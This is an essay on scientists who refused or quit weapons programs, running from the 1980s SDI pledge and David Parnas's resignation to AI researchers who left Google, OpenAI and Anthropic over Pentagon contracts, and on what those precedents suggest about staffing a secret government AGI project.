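President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as "Star Wars", researched a defense against Soviet nuclear missiles that would have had many of its weapons in space. Much of the research was secret, but the program itself was public, and Congress voted on its budget every year.

In the spring of 1985, SDI officials were recruiting university researchers. In March, James Ionson, who ran the office that funded them, told a meeting that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected to this attempt to turn universities into political instruments. At Cornell, a postdoctoral researcher, David Wright, and a graduate student, Lisbeth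 Gronlund, started a campaign against taking the money. By mid-June, according to Physics Today, they were circulating a petition among the faculty.

The final version, developed jointly at Cornell and the University of Illinois, committed its signers "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" (reprinted in Thomsen 2018, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*). The signers argued that a shield good enough to protect the population was not feasible, that a weaker one would speed up the arms race, and that SDI money would bring secrecy into universities. They were also trying to deny the program legitimacy, since they argued that researchers who took part would lend it their institution's name and help it win support in Congress.

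By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, and it had majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today, *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). The organizers said that 57% of the faculty in the top twenty physics departments had signed (Los Angeles Times, *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed (*Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, a newspaper report). John Kogut, an Illinois physicist and one of the organizers, later claimed nearly 7,000 signers, including 21 Nobel laureates (*Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*). More than 500 British scientists made a similar promise (The Scientist, *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*).

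Many of the signers were not giving up much. They included the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and the particle theorist Steven Weinberg, neither of whom was likely to need a grant for missile defense. *Interface with the Public*, a teaching case from the American Physical Society, has students consider whether it is misleading to renounce money that one never meant to seek. Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that the vast majority of the signers worked in fields "not germane" to SDI. But signing carried some risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told a Senate committee that he was not particularly interested in giving the department's money to people who outspokenly rejected its aims, even for basic research.

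Other researchers were eager for the money. By August 1985 academic scientists had sent in close to 2,000 applications. The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* reported that some were excited by the research, while others were short of funds and saw SDI as their only way to survive. An SDI spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the program received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in the first months of 1986 and could afford to fund only 10% of them. If four out of five of those applicants had withdrawn, the program would still have had two proposals for every grant. The spokesman had an interest in making the program sound popular, and his figures do not show how good the proposals were. But Gronlund herself conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it."

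The pledge also missed most of the people who mattered to the program. Simon Worden, an SDI official, pointed out that very little of the program's research was basic. Much of the work took place in industrial and government laboratories, where scientists had little control over who funded them. Physics Today noted that for some of these scientists, signing the pledge would have amounted to promising to resign.

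Most physicists did not object to the research itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. Respondents opposed deploying a missile defense by 62% to 23% but favored basic laboratory research on one by 77% to 21%. Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research or pressing colleagues.

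### Did the pledge slow SDI?

SDI grew much more slowly than the administration wanted, and the space-based defense was never built. Congress appropriated 81% of what the administration requested for fiscal 1985, 78% for 1986 and 65% for 1987, according to figures in Physics Today's *SDI*. Even so, the annual budget more than doubled over those years, to $3.53 billion. In 1988 congressional negotiators limited the next increase to 3%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported the program, complained in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* that SDI had received only half of the $26 billion planned for its first five years.

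The organizers had hoped to slow the program. Kogut said that slower growth would give Congress time to reassess the program and scuttle it (The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*). But Congress had several other reasons to cut the budget. The federal government was running large deficits, the space shuttle *Challenger* had exploded in January 1986, and the weapons were proving harder to develop than their supporters had expected. Physics Today attributed the program's troubles to money, technology and politics, and did not mention the pledge.

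The pledge may still have helped by showing members of Congress how many eminent physicists thought the program was foolish. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, said in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* that it was important to let the public know that scientists did not think the defense would work. If the pledge did help, it was through publicity, because SDI had far more applicants than it could pay, and losing some of them could hardly slow it. Budget cuts could slow it, and in 1986 they forced its managers to limit work on several technologies.

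### David Parnas

The best-known individual to leave SDI was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. In May 1985 the program invited him to join a ten-member panel on the computers that would control the defense in battle, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on June 28, the first known case of a scientist quitting after SDI had hired him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. As a part-time adviser, he had much less to give up than Joseph Rotblat did at Los Alamos.

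His reasons were technical, and he explained them in eight short essays submitted with his resignation and later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). Programmers make large systems reliable by testing them under realistic conditions and fixing the errors they find. SDI's software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing in advance what either would look like, and it would run on a network that the attacker might already have damaged. Nobody could test it realistically before a nuclear war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to fix it. Parnas concluded that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting the system, even once it was finished.

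He could publish this argument because it did not depend on secrets. He was also hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military, because he had worked for the Navy's research laboratory for more than a decade and wrote that he did not object to weapons development in general. Newspapers printed excerpts from the essays, and two scientific journals published them in full. In December, he told a congressional committee that the country could never have confidence in the software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

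The panel could manage without Parnas. Another member, Charles Seitz of Caltech, said he was not convinced either way about whether the defense was feasible, and that the problems were interesting. Parnas's absence can hardly have delayed the program, but his resignation drew attention to a weakness in the software that few members of Congress could have found themselves. It is uncertain how much this influenced them. A panel of leading programmers reached a similar conclusion about the software the next year, so Congress would probably have heard the argument anyway.

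Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts when he spoke out. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said that to his surprise this had not happened, although by then he no longer wanted contracts with the US military.

### The case for staying inside

Many scientists with doubts have stayed in a program, hoping to influence what the government did with the weapon. Insiders learn about decisions while there is still time to change them, and officials may listen to a colleague more readily than to a critic. Someone with fewer scruples may also replace a scientist who leaves.

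The argument for staying in a program to influence it depends partly on whether the scientist is replaceable. If someone else would do the work equally well, a scientist adds little to the weapon by staying and might as well stay for the influence. But the influence is worth having only if the replacement would not have used it in the same way. So scientists who reason like this must believe that a replacement would do the physics as well as they do but would be a less effective critic. This may be true of some of them, but wanting to keep their jobs also gives them a motive to believe it.

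Parnas himself supplies some of the better evidence for staying. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review the design of a new computer. He considered the design incredibly inept, but contractors and civil servants had tied their careers to it. He joined forces with scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory and became a part-time employee there. After several years they convinced senior officers that the project was a waste of money, which he could not have done if he had declined the Navy's invitation.

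The laboratory scientists who could not sign the SDI pledge also spoke up. In June 1986 more than 1,600 scientists and engineers at government and industrial laboratories, many of them working on SDI, asked Congress to slow the growth of the program's funding. J. Carson Mark, who had once led nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos, was one of their allies. These scientists were far fewer than the pledge's signers, but Ionson could not so easily say that they worked in the wrong fields.

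They presented their letter at a news conference sponsored by two senators who had already gathered 48 senators who supported a cut, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun*. The coalition wanted to hold the Pentagon's part of the SDI budget to about $3 billion, and Congress gave it $3.2 billion, a third less than the administration had requested. Since the senators had organized before the letter arrived, the letter probably strengthened their case more than it changed anyone's mind. The scientists had also asked for less than the academics did. They wanted Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, which they continued to do themselves.

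Insiders have also failed, sometimes from senior positions. Leo Szilard's petition did not stop the bombing of Japan. Gronlund describes how Oppenheimer and other Manhattan Project physicists repeatedly urged the US government to use its nuclear monopoly to propose a treaty banning the weapons, but the arms race they feared began anyway. In 1949 the government's scientific advisers unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them. Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Soviet institute but could not turn it toward medicine.

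These cases are few and very different, but insiders seem to have done better when they argued that a project would fail or cost too much than when they argued that a workable weapon was wrong. Officials who want a weapon have their own reasons to listen to practical objections. The Navy had no use for a bad computer, but Truman's military advisers thought a hydrogen bomb would be very useful. The end of the American biological weapons program is a possible exception, since the weapons expert Christopher Davis thought the program was at its peak when Nixon closed it.

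Staying can also change the scientist. Parnas said that colleagues kept telling him "but it is good for my laboratory", even though they knew the defense Reagan had described was not real. Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. Parnas opposed the program by then, which may have colored his account, but he had worked alongside such people for years. He believed they said these things without embarrassment because everyone around them agreed. A scientist who joins a program in order to object to it may, after a few years, care more about the laboratory's budget.

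### Quality, warning and who remains

A program can fill every post and still do poorer work. Los Alamos lost experience in 1950 even as its staff grew, and the SDI pledge discouraged applications from more than half the faculty of the leading physics departments. But SDI could choose the best tenth of the proposals it received, which may have made up for much of the loss. Nobody seems to have compared the research it funded with what it could have funded without the boycott. Poorer work also doesn't necessarily make a weapon less dangerous. A less capable team might build one that is less likely to work when used and more likely to go off by accident.

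Refusal warns the public only if the public hears about it. Franco Rasetti told no scientist in Quebec that he had turned down the Montreal laboratory. Rotblat published his reasons forty years after he left Los Alamos. Pasechnik's disclosures reached two governments within months but did not appear in the British press for more than three years. Parnas published his essays the same year he resigned, while Congress was still deciding how much to spend on SDI. The value of a warning also depends on whether those who hear it can act, and Congress could act on SDI every year. A scientist who refused to join a program that only a few officials knew about might have nobody to warn except those officials.

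When objectors stay away, the people left inside may agree with one another more. By the time Hans Bethe met hostility at Los Alamos in April 1950, many of the doubters had declined to join the laboratory. Officials can also avoid their critics. In April 1986 two SDI officials failed to appear at an evening session of the American Physical Society on the program and physics. Worden explained that it had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". A program that loses its skeptics may miss technical errors as well as moral ones. Stanislaw Ulam exposed the flaw in the first hydrogen bomb design because he decided to check Teller's figures, and people who are sure that a weapon will work have less reason to check.

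There is little direct evidence for this effect, because nobody surveyed the staff of these programs before and after the refusals. SDI kept some of its skeptics, since many of the laboratory scientists who asked Congress to slow it down were still working on it. The effect of one refusal is probably small in a laboratory with many other doubters, but it could be large if nobody else there is willing to object.

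## AI researchers who refused or quit over military and classified work

Since 2018, employees of frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have protested against selling AI to the military, and some have resigned. Like the physicists who boycotted SDI, they have mostly argued in public about work that was not secret. But those who resigned gave up their jobs, whereas many of the physicists renounced grants they had never wanted.

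### Project Maven and Google's return to military work

The first large protest was against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google had a contract to help, and in the spring of 2018 nearly 4,000 of its employees signed a letter asking it to withdraw. About a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. Google then said it would not pursue follow-on work.

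That June, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that listed AI applications the company would not pursue. The list, partly reprinted in Financial Express' *‘Only choice to resign’*, included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract that year.

The protest got Google out of Maven, but the Pentagon carried on by replacing Google with other companies, as the hydrogen bomb program had replaced individual physicists. Palantir's Maven Smart Systems now uses AI to help military personnel identify possible targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*.

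Google returned to military work gradually. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at two American offices, and Google fired about 28 people that week. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that a workers' group puts the eventual total at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disrupting its offices, but some of the fired workers said many of them had never gone inside.

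A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts. The signers were about 5% of the laboratory's staff. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that August that the company had taken no decisive action. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. By May, customers could use its Gemini models on secret and top-secret government systems.

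### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to develop prototypes for the US armed forces. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the planned uses included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". Early in 2026 the Pentagon tried to extend these agreements to its classified networks and wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

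Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In the last week of February, the Pentagon told the company to drop those limits by the 27th or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracting. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out its threat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, for any purpose, but he dropped that claim. In March the company challenged the designation in court.

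This account of the dispute comes mainly from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who supported Anthropic and later resigned from DeepMind. His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the most detailed insider description of an attempt to stop one of these agreements, but he was a participant and had a strong opinion about who had behaved badly.

Anthropic had accepted military work but objected to two uses of its models, so its position was closer to Isidor Rabi's partial refusal than to Lise Meitner's complete one. Because the company refused those uses, its researchers didn't each have to decide whether to quit over them.

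OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said the deal protected the same limits, though some analysts concluded that the language left wide loopholes. Anthropic's stand may have influenced what OpenAI felt it had to promise in public, but it did not keep advanced AI off the classified networks.

Employees of the rival companies tried to prevent this. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed a separate petition that Turner organized within a day or two. In March several researchers from Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. They were helping a competitor, which suggests that their concern was sincere. Urging their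 own companies to refuse also made tactical sense, because a company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival, as Anthropic did.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned after its agreement with the Pentagon became public. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* quotes the company's reply that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski said she would take some time off and remained focused on building "responsible physical AI", so she was probably not leaving her field.

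The Pentagon had also proposed that OpenAI supply a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military user's request. Biddle found the phrase in a contract document that the government released after The Intercept sued for it. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. Either way, the proposal suggests a difference from the older weapons programs. Los Alamos needed its physicists' cooperation until the bomb worked, but a military with a finished model that does what its users ask needs the developers' consent much less, at least until it wants a better model.

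### Google's agreement and the resignations that followed

Turner first campaigned against Google's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers killed two people in January 2026. When the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, he began trying to prevent a similar military deal at Google.

Turner based his plan on the idea that a few people are much harder to replace than the rest. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten of its stars, or even to one. He had in mind Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project and had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner quietly got several senior employees to promise to back Dean if Dean took a firm stand.

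Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal to give Dean something specific to ask for. Under the proposal, a review body chosen by the chief scientist would advise on military contracts. Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose when it did. Turner brought the proposal to a lunch with Dean on March 17, and Dean did not take up the suggestion that he head the review body. In April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They had not evaluated it by the time Google signed.

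Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never accept such terms. On April 27, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject classified military work. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the employees included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and Google signed the agreement a few hours later. Turner says the company never announced the agreement internally and that he heard about it late at night through a group chat.

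Accounts of the agreement's terms differ. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that the agreement limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and requires appropriate human oversight. Turner says it restricts neither surveillance nor weapons, because the relevant passage states only what the Pentagon "should not" do and is not binding. Both accounts can be accurate if the limits are in the text but Google cannot enforce them. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies whose AI it has agreements to use on its classified networks.

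Turner resigned in June. Dean left Google in August, although Pichai tried to keep him. Turner approves of Dean's decision to leave but notes that no public information connects it to the Pentagon. Dean's departure therefore did not test Turner's theory that one indispensable person could have stopped the deal. To test it, Dean would have had to threaten to leave before Google signed, and Turner doubts that he did.

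René Mayrhofer, who had been director of security for the Android platform since 2017, is the most senior person known to have resigned from Google over the agreement. He had signed the open letter of 2018, and he told colleagues on May 18 that he was leaving. Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons; then director René Mayrhofer resigned* quotes his explanation that he was a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. As a European, he also feared that the Pentagon might use Google's products against people like him.

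Mayrhofer already had a tenured post at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, so he had another job when he quit. He acknowledged in *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) that he was "quite privileged" not to depend on his Google salary, and said he did not blame colleagues who stayed. Max Born and Franco Rasetti had the same security from their universities.

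In May, DeepMind employees in Britain began a campaign for union recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted, among other things, an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. This right would let someone decline a task without resigning. It would help less if the military used a general model that the whole laboratory had worked on, because there would be no separate military task to decline.

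Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and could see little of that use. Google replied that it reviewed such contracts against its AI principles and that employees had safe ways to raise concerns.

The other was Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London whose last day was October 20. Her project, which used AI to route electricity more efficiently through power grids, was not military, but she objected to Google's work for the Israeli military and to the Pentagon agreement. According to HR NEWS, she had considered not returning from maternity leave, but a departing colleague put her in touch with the union organizers and she stayed for another year to campaign. When the Pentagon agreement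 became known, she used sick leave and vacation time to stop working. By the end she thought petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike.

Liguori spoke to the BBC even though her contract restricted her from doing so, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. She said colleagues feared that speaking up would damage their careers. The BBC also found other employees who had left or were about to leave, but did not say how many. EconoTimes does not name a new employer for either Liguori or Kirsch.

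### Leaving over the danger of AI itself

Other researchers resigned in 2026 because they thought the technology was too dangerous no matter who used it. The best known is Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and had previously worked at OpenAI. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to build superintelligence first. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms seven months earlier, but that refusal did not address his objection.

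Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who worked on the safety of advanced AI at DeepMind, announced soon afterward that they were leaving. Chughtai feared that humanity was running out of time to avoid a catastrophe, and said he would next help more people work on the problem. Engels joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both men left a laboratory to do related work elsewhere, much as Felix Bloch left Los Alamos for radar research.

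Robert O'Callahan, who had been improving the tools Google uses to design chips, left the same month because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* quotes him as saying that he had found it "practically impossible" to move to a Google project that would not accelerate AI. He wrote that millions of people were helping to speed up AI, so his departure would have a very small effect, but not "no impact". He planned to keep maintaining his debugging software and to study how AI systems could use such tools.

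The same article misleadingly lists Kalinowski among those who left over similar safety concerns. Her stated reasons were military uses and the haste of OpenAI's decision. Mixing the two groups makes it harder to predict what would satisfy either. A contract that reliably excluded surveillance and autonomous weapons might have kept Kalinowski at OpenAI, but it would not have satisfied Coxon or O'Callahan, who objected to how fast companies were building AI. As a pacifist, Mayrhofer might have objected even to that contract.

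Some people had both kinds of reason. Știrile ProTV's fuller version of Kirsch's statement includes his doubt that Google's oversight was good enough to develop superintelligence safely, which several English-language reports leave out. Turner had worked on AI safety for more than two years, but he resigned over the military agreement. Liguori rejected the other group's focus on rogue AI models, telling an interviewer that the danger lay in "a specific human choice" and that this focus let executives avoid responsibility for what they were doing now.

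### Signers, leavers and everyone else

In both 2018 and 2026, far more people signed letters than resigned. The Maven protest had roughly one known resignation for every 300 signatures. By early May 2026, an open letter against Google's military work had about a thousand signatures, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune (2026). Four people named here (Mayrhofer, Turner, Kirsch and Liguori) then left Google over its military work, or one for every 250 signatures. Some people surely left without telling a reporter why, so the similarity of the two ratios may be a coincidence.

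The protests also shrank relative to the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, had fewer than 100,000 employees in 2018 and has well over that now, so the nearly 4,000 signers in 2018 were about 4% of the staff or slightly more, and a thousand signers in 2026 were less than 1%. Dissent was more concentrated at DeepMind. If its 200 signers in 2024 were 5% of its staff, it had about 4,000 employees. The petition to Dean drew a similar number of signatures in 2026, though some came from Google Research. But even if DeepMind has not grown since 2024, the three who left over military work were fewer than one in a thousand of its employees.

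People who did not sign were not necessarily in favor of the agreement. The researcher who spoke to Fortune said many staff still did not know about it a week after Google signed it. Others may have remembered the 2024 dismissals, or agreed with the letter but doubted it would achieve anything. Signing was also a weaker commitment than the SDI boycotters made, since they promised not to take the money. Google's signers asked their employer to turn down a contract but did not say they would quit if it went ahead, so the letters are more like Leo Szilard's petition to Truman than a strike.

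Surveys could in principle measure the opinions of people who neither signed nor left. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI professionals and reported in 2020 that most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. They were more willing if the project had a humanitarian purpose. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the military's use of chatbots and the dispute with Anthropic. It also asked about attitudes, and the events of 2018 and 2026 suggest that most people with negative attitudes still stay in their jobs.

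Liguori's description of her colleagues is consistent with the survey. She told The Intercept that most people at DeepMind supported limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagreed much more about military work in general. Many, she said, accepted the argument that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. She had talked to many colleagues about the subject as an organizer, and because she opposed military work, she had little reason to exaggerate support for it.

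### What quitting a company can show

None of these people had joined a secret weapons program, as Joseph Rotblat had. They worked for companies that sold general-purpose technology to many customers, and they objected when the military became a customer or expanded its use. Those who quit over this would presumably refuse a direct invitation to do similar work in secret, and some who stayed might still refuse to design a weapon. The number of resignations is therefore a rough minimum for how many people at these companies would turn down such an invitation, but it is little help in estimating the maximum.

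These cases show that some AI researchers will give up prestigious jobs over how a government might use their work, even if they aren't doing military work themselves. But leaving was relatively easy. Mayrhofer had tenure, and Engels had offers from two rival companies, though he left for a different reason. A researcher who quit could have far fewer places to go if a government took over the leading laboratories or hired most of the people who understand the newest models, as might happen under some proposals for a state AGI project.

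The employees could object to the agreements only because they knew about them. Reporters had covered the Pentagon's demands for weeks, and Google's staff learned of its agreement from outside the company. If the agreement had been secret, there might have been no letter and no resignations. Even with the agreement public, employees could not find out what the Pentagon was doing with the models. A researcher who improves a general model may be contributing to a weapon without being told, much like the Quaker who worked for Rotblat in Liverpool. Unlike Rotblat, the researcher's managers may not know either.

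People who quit a company can usually explain why publicly. Kalinowski posted her reasons online. Turner published his within weeks, including an account of his dealings with named executives, although he kept the details of his lunch with Dean private. Liguori broke her contract by speaking to the BBC and could be sued. Someone who revealed the contents of a classified program could go to prison, so the public would probably hear less from people who quit a secret project than it did from those who spoke out in 2026.

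The cases also provide little evidence of how a government would treat an individual who refused. The Pentagon punished Anthropic, whose contract it wanted to change. It had no obvious reason to punish Turner or Liguori, whose employer had given it what it asked for. Google, not the government, fired the people who lost their jobs for protesting in 2024.

The agreements went ahead, and the only sign of a lasting effect on the military comes from the 2018 protest. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had once dropped a contract under pressure from its staff, according to a New York Times report that Turner reproduces. Others worried that it might do so again, and the legal brief that Dean and his colleagues had signed that month added to their doubts. The report's sources were anonymous, and Google signed its agreement about six weeks later. Still,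 officials who remember a protest eight years later have a reason to prefer suppliers, and perhaps researchers, who seem unlikely to object.

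## What the precedents predict about a secret AGI project

The researchers who left Google in 2026 over the company's military work objected to what a customer might do with Google's AI. In a secret AGI project, the government would run the work or control the companies that did it, so everyone who stayed would be building the system for the state. There is no public evidence that such a project exists, but several writers have described how one might start and what it would require of its researchers.

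### The proposals and their critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge, more or less "voluntarily", into a joint venture that worked for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be confiscated by the state. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". He thought this would happen whether or not it was wise, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of what AI could do or the discovery that China had infiltrated the labs.

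That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two studies then examined what a national project would involve. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former special forces operators, and concluded that the existing labs were far too easy to spy on. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) took no position on whether centralization was likely or desirable, but proposed ways to make it safer, including giving an expert board legal authority to approve each stage of development and letting even junior technical staff halt a training run until someone senior had looked into their concern.

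*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that the commission chose the wrong model. Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so hostility to the military is unlikely to explain this view. He and Chessen want a public, civilian program like Apollo, which cost about 0.4% of national income each year, a share similar to the Manhattan Project's. They argue that secrecy would concentrate power, make the public distrust AI and encourage a race with China that the United States might lose. They also doubt that secrecy would work, because knowledge of the methods has been spreading around the world since 2017. Recruiting would probably also be easier for an Apollo-style program, since secrecy and clearances were among the main reasons physicists gave in 1950 for staying away from the weapons laboratories.

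Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to the comparison itself, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any government control on free-market grounds and points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control. Ackerman (2026), writing from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants a public takeover because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own.

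The government might also tighten its control gradually, without ever announcing a project. Kalash argued in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) that nationalization usually begins with measures such as equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and the allocation of computing power. By that definition, he thinks it has already begun. If he is right, many researchers will never receive an invitation they could turn down. They will have to decide for themselves which contract or security rule is reason enough to quit.

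### What exists in late 2026

The Trump administration has taken some of these steps. Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that a June 2 executive order set up a voluntary review in which companies show officials their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. Three days later, Trump signed a directive on supplying advanced AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He also told reporters that his team would look into having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Some of the government's policy is already secret. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had to sue for the rules officials use to evaluate frontier models, and received 132 pages that reveal only a small part of them.

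On October 4 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The force coordinates policy and does not build anything. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it has 120 days, until early February 2027, to advise the president on issues including cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. The force is also considering whether to make labs report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

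The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which officials have compared to the Manhattan Project, is public. It started in November 2025 and uses AI to work on scientific problems such as fusion energy and new materials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said early in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory" (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

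A secret project could in principle exist already. *Situational Awareness* notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But a project that had merged the leading labs or hired away their best-known researchers would be hard to hide, so those parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast remain hypothetical. The trillions of dollars he expects Congress to provide are also hypothetical, and may have become less likely. In *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Novak reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and expects them to investigate the administration once they take their seats.

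### How well the analogy fits

The historical argument is that states have repeatedly asked scientists to build terrible weapons in secret, few refused, and the refusals seldom caused much delay. By this argument, a state that asked AI researchers to build AGI could expect the same. How well the argument holds depends on whether AI researchers would face similar pressures and have similar alternatives.

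**War or peace.** Joseph Rotblat and Felix Bloch went to Los Alamos because they feared an enemy, and the Korean War helped bring Hans Bethe back to work on the hydrogen bomb. The United States and China are rivals in AI but are not at war. A project that started now would therefore recruit in conditions closer to those of early 1950, before the Korean War, than to those of 1943, although a war could change that within days.

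The researchers might also have to take the government's word for how close the enemy was to AGI. At Los Alamos, General Groves tried to limit the spread of the news that there would be no German bomb. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, relays a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman, who wanted government money, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". The officials looked into it and found no evidence. Researchers on a secret project would have no way to check such a claim if officials made it to them.

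**Knowledge of the purpose.** AI researchers have argued about AGI in public for years, so a recruiter couldn't hide the purpose of the work from them the way Glenn Seaborg hid the bomb from his chemists. They would know less about how the government meant to use the result. Sella Nevo, who led a study of how to protect AI models, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the strictest isolation would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models. Most researchers might therefore not need to move, and could improve parts of the system from ordinary offices without seeing how it was used.

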